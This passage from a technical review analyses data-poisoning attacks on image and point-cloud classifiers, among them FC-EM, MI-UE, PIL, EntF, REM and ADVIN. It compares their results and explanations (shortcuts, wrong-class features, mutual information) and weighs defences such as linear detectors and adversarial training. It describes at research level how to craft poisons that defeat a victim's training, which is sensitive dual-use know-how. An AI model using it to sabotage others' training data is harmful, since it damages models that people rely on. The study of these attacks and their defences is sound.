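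They solve this by keeping cross-entropy for training the reference model but using a feature loss for the perturbations. They call the attack feature collision error-minimisation (FC-EM). Its loss, which is the same as the later similarity term of MI-UE, pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Despite its name, FC-EM has little in common with the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues. The table compares FC-EM with cross-entropy on ModelNet40. The last two columns give the Chamfer distance in units of $10^{-4}$.

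| Network and type of limit | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, feature loss | Distance, cross-entropy | Distance, feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, penalty | 90.70% | 86.22% | 27.67% | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| PointNet++, penalty | 93.06% | 87.52% | 31.12% | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| DGCNN, penalty | 92.64% | 85.21% | 32.46% | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| PointNet, fixed limit | 90.70% | 82.98% | 59.52% | 29.7 | 42.0 |

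On PointNet the feature loss also produced about five times as much distortion, which could explain part of its advantage. But when Zhu and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 20, the distortion fell to 2.0, close to the 1.7 for cross-entropy, and accuracy was still only 59.28%. On PointNet++ the cross-entropy noise was larger than the feature-loss noise but did far less damage. The direction of the noise must therefore matter too, and vanishing noise is not the whole reason cross-entropy fails.

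The attacks also used different batch sizes, 128 objects for FC-EM and 32 for the others. This difference probably matters little, because a PointNet victim had 29.01% accuracy when FC-EM used batches of 32. The comparison does not include cross-entropy with batches of 128. Both attacks ran for 200 epochs with ten PGD steps of equal size.

The advantage extends beyond ModelNet40. On scans of blood vessels in the brain, where the task is to recognise aneurysms, FC-EM reduced the F1 score of PointNet++ from 0.821 to zero, because the network classified every vessel as healthy. The F1 score combines the share of aneurysms found with the share of aneurysm predictions that are correct. Penalised cross-entropy reduced the score only to 0.545, with more than four times the distortion.

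The two losses also behaved differently during ordinary training. As cross-entropy fell, the feature loss did not converge and even rose. Under neural collapse it should fall, because the features of each class draw together. The choice of layer may explain the conflict. For PointNet, Zhu and colleagues measure the feature loss on 1,024 features that the standard classifier passes through several more layers, whereas neural collapse concerns the penultimate layer. Cosine similarity also measures angles from the origin, while the equal angles in neural collapse are measured from the common mean. If the features of all classes share a large common component, their cosines can remain high even when the classes are well separated. The experiment changes both the layer and the loss, and an attack using the same feature loss at the penultimate layer would separate their effects.

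Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect more damage. They argue that each row of the last layer's weights tends to align with the features of its class, so separating the classes in feature space should make the rows less alike. In their measurements, the rows were less similar with FC-EM than with cross-entropy. They also prove that some noise makes the dataset linearly separable with an average Chamfer distance of at most the order of $\ell/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\ell$ is the lowest loss of any linear classifier on the clean data and $\gamma$ is the largest cosine between two rows. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0 would reduce this bound to a quarter. However, the theorem establishes only that such noise exists, not that FC-EM finds it. Linear separability also does not guarantee damage by itself, as the linear classifier trained on MI-UE images showed.

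Adding a feature term to error-maximising poisons helped less. The reference model was a fixed PointNet trained on clean data, and the attacker kept the cross-entropy term and the distance penalty.

| Error-maximising poison with a distance penalty | Clean accuracy | Chamfer distance (× $10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 75.32% | 5.5 |
| Untargeted, with feature term | 61.71% | 11.8 |
| Class-targeted | 72.61% | 5.1 |
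| Class-targeted, with feature term | 52.88% | 7.0 |

The untargeted attack raises the feature loss, which spreads out each class and mixes it with the others, while the class-targeted attack lowers the feature loss computed with the target labels. If every class has its own target, objects that shared a label still share one after relabeling, so lowering the loss still tightens each original class. Both mixing and tightening the classes increased the damage when combined with a suitable output loss.

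Adding the feature term also distorted the objects more, by a factor of about 2.1 for the untargeted attack and 1.4 for the class-targeted one. The term reduced accuracy more in the class-targeted attack while adding less distortion, which fits the idea that tightening makes the pattern for each wrong class more consistent. Without a comparison at equal distortion, it is unclear how much of the extra accuracy loss in either attack comes from the feature term itself. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the term needs many rounds of optimisation to work well, whereas these attacks compute their perturbations only once.

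## What networks learn from the poisoned data

A clean accuracy of 10% shows that a victim network has learned the wrong thing, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. The network may have learned real features under the wrong labels, a pattern that clean images lack, or a good feature extractor with a bad classification head. To distinguish these cases, researchers have relabelled the poisoned images, fitted simpler models to them, moved the noise from one image to another and measured how similar clean and poisoned features are.

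### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues attribute the effect of error-maximising poisons to the features that PGD adds. When PGD perturbs an image of a dog towards the class "cat", the image gains features that normally indicate cats but keeps the label "dog", so the victim network learns to associate those features with dogs. These features are non-robust, meaning that they predict the class in ordinary images but a small perturbation can add or remove them.

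If this is right, the poisons should become good training data once their labels match the added features. Fowl and colleagues tested this by relabelling each image with the class that the reference model assigned to it after the attack, leaving the pixels unchanged. They then trained new victim models on the relabelled images.

| Clean accuracy after training on | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet |
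|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons with original labels | 6.25% | 10.98% | 7.03% |
| Poisons with the predicted class as label | 78.98% | 74.95% | 77.72% |
| Poisons with the predicted probabilities as label | 75.69% | 75.88% | 73.57% |
| House numbers with the predicted class as label | 30.19% | 31.13% | 40.71% |
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 92.24% | 94.68% |

Training with the new labels raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 70 points, although a person would call nearly all of those labels wrong. The network still made nearly four times as many errors as one trained on clean data, so Fowl and colleagues are generous in describing the result as almost as good as training on clean images.

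The house numbers are a control, because the new labels come from a trained network and might reveal its class boundaries whatever the images contain. Photographs of house numbers contain no animals or vehicles, yet training on them with labels from the same network gave 30% accuracy, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Information about the boundaries could therefore explain part of the gain but not most of it. The control may understate this effect, because house numbers look very different from the images that the boundaries are meant to separate. But labels that give full probabilities should reveal more about the boundaries than labels that give a single class, and they led to lower accuracy on four of the five architectures that Fowl and colleagues tried.

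Another experiment used class-targeted poisons, which push aeroplanes towards "cat", cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". Every image was given its target label, and then all photographs of cats were deleted. The only images still labelled "cat" were perturbed aeroplanes, but the victim recognised clean cats anyway. It tended to call clean frogs trucks. It could hardly have called them frogs, because deleting the cats had removed every image labelled "frog". But the photographs of frogs were labelled "truck", so the victim had also learned something of what frogs look like. A victim of these poisons apparently learns both the added features and the content of the photographs, and when the images keep their original labels, the added features have more influence on its predictions.

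Moving features a long way does not seem to be enough to make a strong poison. Fowl and colleagues also tried a "feature explosion" loss, which left a ResNet-18 victim with 83.26% accuracy. They do not define the loss, but its name suggests that it drives features far from their starting point without aiming at another class. If so, its weak result fits the idea that a strong error-maximising poison needs features that are meaningful in clean images.

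### Patterns that a simple model can find

Error-minimising noise needs a different explanation, because its pattern need not mean anything in clean images. The usual explanation is that the network learns the noise as a shortcut, often a very simple one. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) credits Da Yu and colleagues with observing that a linear classifier can separate the perturbations of different classes. The paper also proves the stronger claim that, for some artificial poisons, the poisoned images themselves are linearly separable.

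In the simplest of these poisons, every image of class $c$ gets the same pattern $v_c$, whose entries are $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability. Consider a linear classifier that uses the patterns themselves as its weights. On an image of class $y$, its score for class $c$ is

$$v_c\cdot(x+v_y) = v_c\cdot x + v_c\cdot v_y .$$

For the correct class, the last term equals $d\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of colour values. This is about 3.0 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For a wrong class, the products mostly cancel, typically leaving a term of around ±0.05. The photograph contributes $v_c\cdot x$, another sum with random signs, whose typical size is at most about 1.7. The correct class's term grows in proportion to $d$ and the others only with $\sqrt{d}$, so the correct class has the highest total if the images are large enough.

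For $N$ images and $C$ classes, the theorem puts the probability of perfect separation at no less than

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 the bound is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same budget, number of images and number of classes, the images would have to be about 290 by 290 pixels before the bound became useful. In practice small images are enough, and the classifier labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images correctly.

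Clean images are much harder for a linear model to fit than poisoned ones, and it fits only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10. Zhu, Yu and Gao use this difference to detect poison. They train a linear or two-layer network on a suspect dataset and flag the dataset as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The linear version misses some attacks. On CIFAR-100, it fits only 37.41% of the error-maximising poisons, compared with 31.71% of the clean images. The two-layer network fits 83.34% of these poisons and only 26.52% of the clean images, so the labels are still easy to learn from the poisoned images, but not with a linear model.

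Their second detector shows how little a network trained on poisoned data relies on the photographs themselves. Between training and testing, it shifts the brightness of every pixel by half the full range. This lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images to between 42% and 49%. For the five poisons in the main comparison, accuracy on held-out poisoned images stays above 90%, although the shift is about 16 times the poison budget.

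### Poisons from a linear classifier

If simple patterns are enough, an attacker should not need a deep reference model. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (PIL) tests this idea. The attacker trains a linear classifier $f_{\mathrm{lin}}$ on clean images, freezes it and chooses each perturbation to minimise

$$\lambda\,L\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\delta),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

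with $\lambda = 0.9$. The attacker then publishes $x-\delta$. The second term favours published images for which the linear classifier gives every class equal probability. The first makes $\delta$ look like the correct class. Because the attacker subtracts $\delta$, each published image contains linear evidence against its own label, and the victim learns to treat this evidence as a sign of the label. PIL is therefore a close relative of error-maximising poisons, with a linear reference model in place of a deep one.

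PIL works about as well as attacks that use deep networks. A ResNet-18 trained on PIL images had 12.77% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 92.11% when trained on unpoisoned images. PIL's perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds to compute, while error-minimising noise took almost half an hour.

Victims of some attacks respond to the noise itself. In one test, the experimenters added perturbations from random training images to clean test photographs and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the label of the perturbation's original image. The PIL victim scored 96.36%, and a victim of neural tangent generalisation attacks scored 88.49%, but a victim of robust error-minimising noise scored 17.97%. A two-layer network can fit the robust error-minimising poison almost perfectly, so those images contain an easy pattern, which seems to depend on how the noise combines with the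 particular photograph.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. The evidence is indirect, since the paper measures linearity by how much accuracy a network loses under FGSM, a single-step attack. Networks trained on partly poisoned data lost more accuracy than comparable networks. With half the training images perturbed and an attack step of 1/255, the additional loss was 10 to 25 percentage points for all eight poisons tested.

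However, FGSM measures how steep a function is at least as much as how linear it is. A linear function with small weights barely changes under such an attack, while a network that relies on faint patterns must be sensitive to faint changes, whether or not it is linear. This simpler explanation fits the paper's finding that PIL generally increases the singular values of the network's input–output derivatives, which measure sensitivity. A better test of linearity would compare the actual change in the network's output with the change that its gradient predicts.

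### Shortcuts that a linear model cannot find

Autoregressive poisons show that a shortcut need not be linear. Each class has its own fixed rule for computing each noise value from its neighbours. For example, in a row of four values, each value in class A could repeat the previous one, while each value in class B could be the previous one with its sign reversed. The first value can be positive or negative, so class A contains both $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1,-1)$.

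A linear classifier scores a pattern by multiplying each value by a weight, summing the results and adding an offset. The two patterns of class A are opposites, so their scores average to the offset, and the same holds for class B. To classify all four patterns correctly, the offset would have to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so no linear classifier can do it. A convolutional filter that subtracts each value from the next one gives only zeros for class A and large values for class B, and a nonlinear layer can then separate them.

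Autoregressive poisons contain a shortcut that only a suitable network can learn. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear model fits 48.13% of the poisoned images, about the same as the 47.99% it fits of the clean ones. The poison does not harm a two-layer network (56.75% accuracy with poison and 56.15% without) and reduces the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, only from 80.68% to 73.33%, but a ResNet-18 falls to 17.41%. When *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* added autoregressive noise to clean test images, the victim network predicted the noise's class 99.52% of the time, showing that it had learned the shortcut.

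Zhu and colleagues also object to the linear explanation because the poisons harmed a ResNet-18 more than linear classifiers, whereas a purely linear pattern would be expected to harm the linear classifiers more. As with MI-UE, linear classifiers trained on three other poisons kept most of their accuracy on clean images, at 32% to 34%. A ResNet-18 trained on the four poisons got between 10% and 24%.

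This comparison may be weaker evidence than it appears, because linear separability was measured without data augmentation, while the victims were normally trained with random crops and flips. Zhu, Yu and Gao report that augmentation can easily break linear separability, so the linear victims may have kept using the photographs because they could no longer fit the noise. A two-layer network can still fit most poisons under augmentation, and MI-UE lowers its clean accuracy from 56.15% to 17.82%.

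More direct evidence comes from removing the linear pattern. Orthogonal projection, a defence from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images and removes the directions it uses from each image. In the tests of Zhu and colleagues, training on clean images with this defence gave 88.82% accuracy. The defence restored accuracy to 85.28% for the noise of Ren and colleagues but to only 19.29% for MI-UE, although a linear model fits almost all the images in both cases. MI-UE must therefore contain some other pattern that a deep network can use. The test doesn't perfectly isolate the linear pattern, because the defence also restored accuracy to 84.69% for autoregressive poisons, which have no linear pattern to remove. The projection probably damages other delicate patterns too.

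### Lost mutual information

Zhu and colleagues compare all these attacks by estimating the mutual information between a victim's clean and poisoned features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, too many for a direct estimate, so they project the clean features onto one random direction and the poisoned features onto another. They estimate the mutual information between the two projections from a histogram and average over 2,000 pairs of directions. They do this separately for each class, then average over the classes.

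| CIFAR-10 training data | Clean accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94% | 0.629 |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 23.11% | 0.613 |
| Ren and colleagues' noise | 11.25% | 0.609 |
| Game-theoretic noise | 12.04% | 0.590 |
| Error-maximising poison | 11.21% | 0.587 |
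| Stable error-minimising noise | 14.78% | 0.575 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 0.562 |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 0.497 |

All nine attacks lower the mutual information more than random noise does. Across the nine attacks and random noise, the loss of mutual information and the loss of accuracy have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.78. Random noise, which is harmless, and MI-UE, which Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information, raise this correlation because they lie at opposite ends of the ranking. Among the eight earlier attacks alone, the correlation is 0.57. With so few attacks, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven.

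Linear separability predicts the accuracy drop less well than mutual information does. Across the nine attacks, its correlation with the drop is 0.28, compared with 0.70 for mutual information.

The absolute values mean little because the histogram has 10,000 cells (100 bins on each axis) and a class has only 5,000 training images. With so few images per cell, the estimate would be above zero even for unrelated features. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with three other estimators (kernel densities, nearest neighbours and a small neural network). The numbers changed, but effective poisons still had lower mutual information than clean data, and MI-UE had the lowest. The histogram is therefore unlikely to explain the result. All four estimates share the random projections, however, so the comparison does not test their effect.

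EntF was among the cases with high mutual information, which fits the pattern because a ResNet-18 trained on it in the standard way kept 91.96% accuracy. EntF reduces accuracy under adversarial training, but Zhu and colleagues do not report its mutual information in that setting.

### Depth

They also found that mutual information and accuracy both fall further as networks become more powerful. With MI-UE, a linear classifier loses 2.5 points of accuracy and 0.038 of mutual information, LeNet-5 loses 71 points and 0.133, and ResNet-18 loses 84.5 points and 0.215. The linear classifier's features are the pixels themselves, so the victim's training cannot affect the mutual information, and all four attacks tested lower it by almost the same amount.

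This trend partly reflects how much accuracy each network has to lose, since a linear classifier reaches only 39% without poison. Depth matters less among networks that are already strong. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the loss of mutual information under MI-UE grows from 0.215 to 0.270, but clean accuracy stays at about 10%. The accuracy drop is 1.15 points larger for ResNet-152, and 1.10 of those points come from its higher accuracy without poison.

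### Why the correlation is not a mechanism

A victim that relies on added noise will compute different features for the clean and poisoned versions of an image. Lower mutual information could therefore result from learning a shortcut rather than cause the drop in accuracy. The experiment that penalised mutual information directly comes closer to a causal test, but the penalty also changed the attack in other ways.

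Adversarial training provides a counterexample. Error-minimising noise lowers mutual information by 0.0722 under standard training and 0.0731 under adversarial training, but accuracy falls by 70.28 points under standard training and only 0.53 under adversarial training. Random noise alone lowers mutual information by 0.0375 under standard training and 0.0524 under adversarial training, so adversarial training may make features more sensitive to any noise by this measure. After subtracting these amounts, the drop due to the poison is still only 40% smaller under adversarial training (0.0207 versus 0.0347), while the accuracy loss almost disappears.

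The earlier toy example shows that accuracy can fall without any loss of information. Shifting $z$ by 3 against the label adds the same constant to every image of a class, so the clean value still determines the poisoned value exactly. Mutual information is as high as it can be, yet the victim's accuracy on clean data falls to 16%.

A network can also classify perfectly when its measured mutual information is zero. Suppose a feature extractor computes only the correct class of each image. Zhu and colleagues estimate mutual information within each class, where these features are constant, so their estimate would be zero. Their measure leaves out the information a classifier needs most, which is the class an image belongs to.

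### What a new head could recover

Clean accuracy depends on both the feature extractor and the head. To separate their contributions, one can freeze a victim's extractor and replace its head with one fitted to clean images. In the earlier example, the victim whose clean accuracy fell to 67% still had access to both the content number and the pattern number, so a new head could ignore the pattern and reach 84%. If the extractor had discarded the content number, no new head could do better than guessing. The new head's accuracy needs a baseline, since even an untrained extractor's features separate images to some extent.

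For class-targeted error-maximising poisons, the head may not need refitting. Giving these poisons their target labels only renames the classes, so every "cat" becomes "frog", every "frog" becomes "truck", and so on. Class names don't affect training, so the result is the same kind of network with the ten rows of its head in a different order. If the relabelled images train an accurate classifier, a victim trained on the original labels must have an equally good feature extractor.

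Fowl and colleagues report exact accuracies after relabelling only for untargeted poisons. If class-targeted ones respond similarly, reordering the rows of a ResNet-18 victim's classification head would raise its accuracy from about 7% to between 70% and 80%. The victim's errors support this estimate because they closely follow the attacker's permutation, and reordering the head would correct such errors.

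Reordering cannot help a victim of error-minimising noise, because clean images lack the pattern that its head uses. Refitting the head would help only to the extent that the extractor learned real image content before the shortcut brought the training loss close to zero. It probably learned some, since these victims classify about 24% of clean images correctly with their original heads, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This result does not show how much accuracy a better head could recover.

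Refitting the head would be particularly useful for EntF, because its plots of overlapping classes show only the reference model's features. If a new linear head could separate clean images by class using the victim's features, the overlap would not be the main problem.

### Which explanation fits which objective

The same explanation can fit attacks with output-loss and feature-space objectives. Error-minimising noise lowers an output loss, while MI-UE clusters each class more tightly in feature space, but both produce patterns that predict the label only in poisoned images. The shortcut explanation fits these attacks best, as long as it allows for nonlinear shortcuts.

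Learning wrong-class features is consistent with the error-maximising poisons, whose reference model was trained on clean images. It may also explain EntF-pull, since a pull towards another class can begin with the same PGD step as class-targeted cross-entropy. Relabelling EntF-pull's images with their destination class would test this, because the new labels should make the images much more useful for training if the attack adds real features of that class than if it mainly blurs the classes together. EntF-push and the Bayes-error attack have no destination class, so the best available explanation for them is still that images with different labels come to share features.

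## Clean accuracy under standard and adversarial training

Adversarial training removes most of the shortcuts that ruin a network under standard training, and researchers once considered it a sufficient defence. Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 victim and a poison budget of 8/255. The table gives the victim's clean accuracy. REM and SEM are versions of error-minimising noise built to withstand adversarial training.

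| Poison | Standard training | AT, 2/255 | AT, 4/255 | AT, 6/255 | AT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimising (EM) | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Error-maximising (AP) | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| REM | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| SEM | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
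| EntF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

(REM and SEM have the same figure at 8/255, which may be a copying error.)

Accuracy under standard training is a poor way to rank the strongest attacks, because they all reduce it to close to the 10% expected from guessing. With half the poison budget, a perturbation limit of 4/255, MI-UE still reduced the victim's accuracy to 10.49%. A vision transformer separates the attacks a little better than a ResNet does. Its accuracy was 15.51% with MI-UE, 24.21% with error-maximising poison and 27.35% with error-minimising noise.

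The attacks differ much more in effectiveness under adversarial training. Error-maximising poison still does great damage at a training budget of 2/255, but at 4/255 the victim comes within two points of its accuracy without poison. Two other attacks already fail at 2/255. The noise of Ren and colleagues leaves clean accuracy at 11.25% under standard training but 91.70% at 2/255, and with autoregressive noise it rises from 17.41% to 92.45%. An attack that is highly effective under standard training can therefore depend on a pattern that very mild adversarial training removes.

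EntF shows the opposite pattern. It lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points under standard training, but by 9 to 12 points at each of the four adversarial-training budgets. A victim who knew that the data contained EntF would do best to use standard training. The choice is harder for a victim who doesn't know the attack. The worst accuracy in each column rises steadily with the budget, from 9.95% to 70.56%, but that protection lowers accuracy by 9.35 points if the data are not poisoned.

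### Why adversarial training looked sufficient

Tao and colleagues proved that the loss on clean images is at most the adversarial loss on poisoned ones when the victim's perturbation budget is at least as large as the attacker's. This bound is the theoretical reason adversarial training helps protect clean accuracy. They also analysed a simple model that shows what happens to individual features.

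In this model, an image consists of one strong feature with mean $y$ and $d$ weak ones with mean $\eta y$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. Each feature varies independently around its mean with standard deviation 1. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is enough to reverse the weak features' means to $-\eta y$ or strengthen them to $3\eta y$.

Standard training gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean $m$ in the training data. The best linear classifier under adversarial training with budget $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ instead uses the weights

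$$w_j \propto \mathrm{sign}(m_j)\,\max\big(|m_j| - \epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}},\,0\big).$$

Adversarial training subtracts the budget from the strength of every feature and drops the features weaker than the budget. The following accuracies on clean data are for $\eta = 0.01$, 10,000 weak features and equal budgets of 0.02.

| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92% | 84% |
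| Weak features reversed | 50% | 84% |
| Weak features strengthened | 90% | 92% |

Reversing the features corresponds to raising the output loss of a reference model trained on clean images, and strengthening them corresponds to lowering it. Adversarial training repairs both kinds of damage by dropping the reversed features entirely and scaling the strengthened ones back to about their original importance.

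More generally, suppose both budgets equal $\epsilon$ and a feature has a positive mean $m$ in clean images. The attacker can lower the mean only to $m-\epsilon$, which is still above $-\epsilon$, so by the formula the classifier never gives the feature a weight with the wrong sign. The classifier also ignores a pattern that is uninformative in clean images, because the attacker can raise its mean from zero only to $\epsilon$. The attacker can still weaken useful features enough that the classifier drops them. For example, adversarial training on clean data keeps a feature with mean $1.5\epsilon$, but the classifier drops it if the attacker lowers the mean to $0.5\epsilon$. At worst, the classifier's weights are the same as after adversarial training on clean data with a budget of $2\epsilon$.

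This linear model allows moderate damage at equal budgets, but only from attacks that remove useful features, as EntF does. MI-UE is harder to explain because it seems to work mainly by adding patterns, which the model implies should disappear at 8/255. Perhaps MI-UE also weakens some real features, or perhaps deep networks differ from the linear model in a way that matters here.

The early experiments showed no such exceptions. Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Standard training left between 9.40% and 61.35% accuracy, while adversarial training left between 82.84% and 86.74%, compared with 85.18% on clean data. The weakest attack lowered the output loss of a fixed reference model trained on clean images, which agrees with the earlier argument that error-minimising noise needs a reference model trained alongside it.

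Training on randomly perturbed images hardly helped, except against one attack that adds the same random pattern to every image of a class. Accuracy under that attack rose from 10.12% to 27.56% with random perturbations and to 84.57% with adversarial ones. The victim needs to train on the worst perturbation within the budget because a random one is unlikely to cancel the attacker's pattern.

A victim often needs less than the full budget for adversarial training. When the Euclidean length of each perturbation was limited to 0.5, Tao and colleagues got the best accuracy with training budgets between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. The defence can therefore work well at budgets where the bound gives no guarantee.

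For an actual dataset, the guarantee covers only the clean originals of the training images. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence relies on generalisation to extend it to new images, and they do not bound the resulting error.

### Adversarial training inside the attack

An attacker who expects adversarial training can include it in the output-loss objective. REM, the attack from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, solves

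$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_i\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{poi}}}\; \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\; L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\eta_i$ is now the perturbation that the victim's adversarial training would add to image $i$. The attacker first finds the $\eta_i$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the poison $\delta_i$ to lower the loss despite it. The reference model trains adversarially on the poisoned images in between. Ordinary error-minimising noise only has to make an image easy to classify, while REM has to keep it easy under every perturbation within $\epsilon_a$.

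SEM (stable error-minimising noise) is a later variant that also uses an adversarially trained reference model, but it optimises the poison against random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. This takes less compute. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, SEM also reduced clean accuracy more than REM did under standard training and under adversarial training at radii of 2/255 and 4/255.

When the victim trains adversarially with a perturbation budget of 4/255, both attacks work, reducing clean accuracy to 39.45% and 29.77%, compared with 84.29% for plain error-minimising noise. At 6/255 they have almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these attacks fail once the victim's budget exceeds half the poison budget.

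Poisoning can still work when the adversarial training budget exceeds half the poison budget. Suppose the attacker raises a pixel by 8 levels in one class and lowers it by 8 in another, a difference of 16 levels. Adversarial training can move each class towards the other by its own budget, so the remaining difference is 8 levels at a budget of 4/255, 4 levels at 6/255 and zero at 8/255. A network could in principle still use a difference of 4 levels spread over thousands of pixels. The MI-UE result suggests that real networks do, because the victim's clean accuracy is only 45.55% at 6/255. The damage from REM and SEM may therefore fall sharply more because of the strength of adversarial training their attackers prepared for than because the training budget passes half the poison budget.

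### How much EntF costs an adversarially trained victim

Wen and colleagues reported that, when both budgets are 8/255, EntF lowers clean accuracy by 13.31 points, seven times the drop from earlier attacks. In their comparison, Zhu and colleagues found a drop of only 9.38 points, about four times the drop from error-maximising poison.

Differences in the reference model or the victim's training schedule are more plausible causes of the gap than chance or the choice between EntF-push and EntF-pull. The baselines do not explain it, since the two groups measured 84.88% and 85.10% without poison. Chance is unlikely because the standard error of a single accuracy near 75% on 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points. EntF-push and EntF-pull differed by 1.4 points in Wen's dissertation, so using different variants would account for only a minority of the gap.

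Even the smaller figure represents a large loss of training data, because accuracy rises slowly with the number of images. Judging by Wen and colleagues' results for smaller clean datasets, an accuracy of 75.72% corresponds to discarding roughly three quarters of the training data, compared with the 83% they gave for their own drop.

Both groups therefore found damage at equal budgets, so the claim that adversarial training always suffices is wrong. But EntF is no longer the strongest attack in that setting. MI-UE lowers the victim's clean accuracy by 14.54 points at 8/255, and its lead is larger at every smaller budget.

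### The objective and the reference model

EntF's success depends on its adversarially trained reference model, not only on its feature-space objective. Standard training picks up many non-robust features, so a reference model trained that way leads the attacker to perturb features that adversarial training then discards. EntF moves images in the feature space of an adversarially trained model, where it has to change features that survive small perturbations. The victim relies on the same kind of feature, so these changes affect what it learns.

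This argument supports using a robust reference model, but it gives no reason to prefer distances between feature vectors to cross-entropy, because PGD can change robust features with either loss. EntF differs from most earlier attacks in both its reference model and its loss, so comparing them shows only the combined effect.

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) generated poisons with the output-loss attack of Fowl and colleagues, changing only whether the reference model had standard or adversarial training. They then measured the robust accuracy of adversarially trained victims, which is their accuracy on test images perturbed by PGD. Poisons from the standard model were almost useless, while those from the adversarially trained model lowered robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. The reference model evidently matters a great deal even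 without a feature-space objective.

Wen's experiments kept the robust reference model but changed the objective. On CIFAR-10, untargeted cross-entropy had 90% of EntF-push's effect, so the feature-space objective accounts for only a small part of EntF's damage on that dataset.

However, MI-UE harms adversarially trained victims even though its reference model undergoes no adversarial training, so a robust reference model is not necessary. Error-minimising noise differs from MI-UE mainly in using the output loss instead of a feature-space objective. At 8/255, adversarially trained victims reach 84.57% clean accuracy under error-minimising noise and 70.56% under MI-UE. This is the best evidence that a feature-space objective can itself make an attack more effective against adversarial training, although the two attacks also follow different schedules.

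That does not hold for feature-space objectives in general. The contrastive attack of Ren and colleagues also optimises similarities between features, but it leaves 84.10% accuracy at 8/255. An experiment could help separate the effects of the objective and the reference model by running cross-entropy, the centroid distance and the MI-UE loss, each with a standard and a robust reference model, on the same schedule.

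### A consistent wrong class

Wang and colleagues then built ADVIN, an output-loss attack designed for robust features. It lowers the cross-entropy on a wrong class, always the next one in the list. The reference model starts from random weights and trains adversarially on the perturbed images, labelled with their wrong classes. The attacker alternates between 60 PGD steps on the perturbations and 30 updates to the model until the model assigns 99% of the images to their wrong classes, which usually takes at most five rounds. The published images keep their original labels.

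| Poison, for an adversarially trained victim on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 51.71% |
| Error-minimising noise | 73.42% | 13.34% |
| Error-maximising poison | 78.83% | 47.89% |
| ADVIN | 56.52% | 0.57% |

ADVIN lowers clean accuracy by 28.6 points, about twice as much as EntF or MI-UE, but its poison budget was 32/255, four times the usual one. Its clean baseline almost exactly matches that of Zhu and colleagues for adversarial training at 8/255, which suggests that the victim's budget was far below the attacker's. If so, Tao and colleagues' bound would not apply.

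The attack's success depended on the choice of wrong class. Wang and colleagues also tried targeting a random wrong class, the least likely one and the most confusing one for each image, and all three failed. Two other schemes gave all images in a class the same target, with a different target for each class. With a fixed reference model, these schemes reduced robust accuracy to between 30% and 35%. Training the reference model along with the poison lowered it further, to 0.6%.

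The linear model helps explain why this approach needs a large budget. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 levels in clean images. With a poison budget of 32 levels, the attacker can reverse it to −28, and adversarial training with a budget of 8 still leaves it at −20. The victim model then learns the feature with its sign reversed, which works only if the attack shifts the whole class in the same direction. When the poisoning and training budgets are equal, no feature stays reversed, so the attacker gains nothing by using a consistent wrong class. This agrees with Wen's test of ADVIN, where the attack did no damage.

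The failure of the most confusing class as a target is harder to reconcile with Wen's results, where untargeted cross-entropy worked well even though it also tends to push an image towards its most probable wrong class. However, Wang and colleagues compared the targets by robust accuracy, while Wen measured clean accuracy. The different poison budgets could also matter, since a small change may leave an image between two classes when a large one would move it into the wrong class.

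### One poison for both kinds of training

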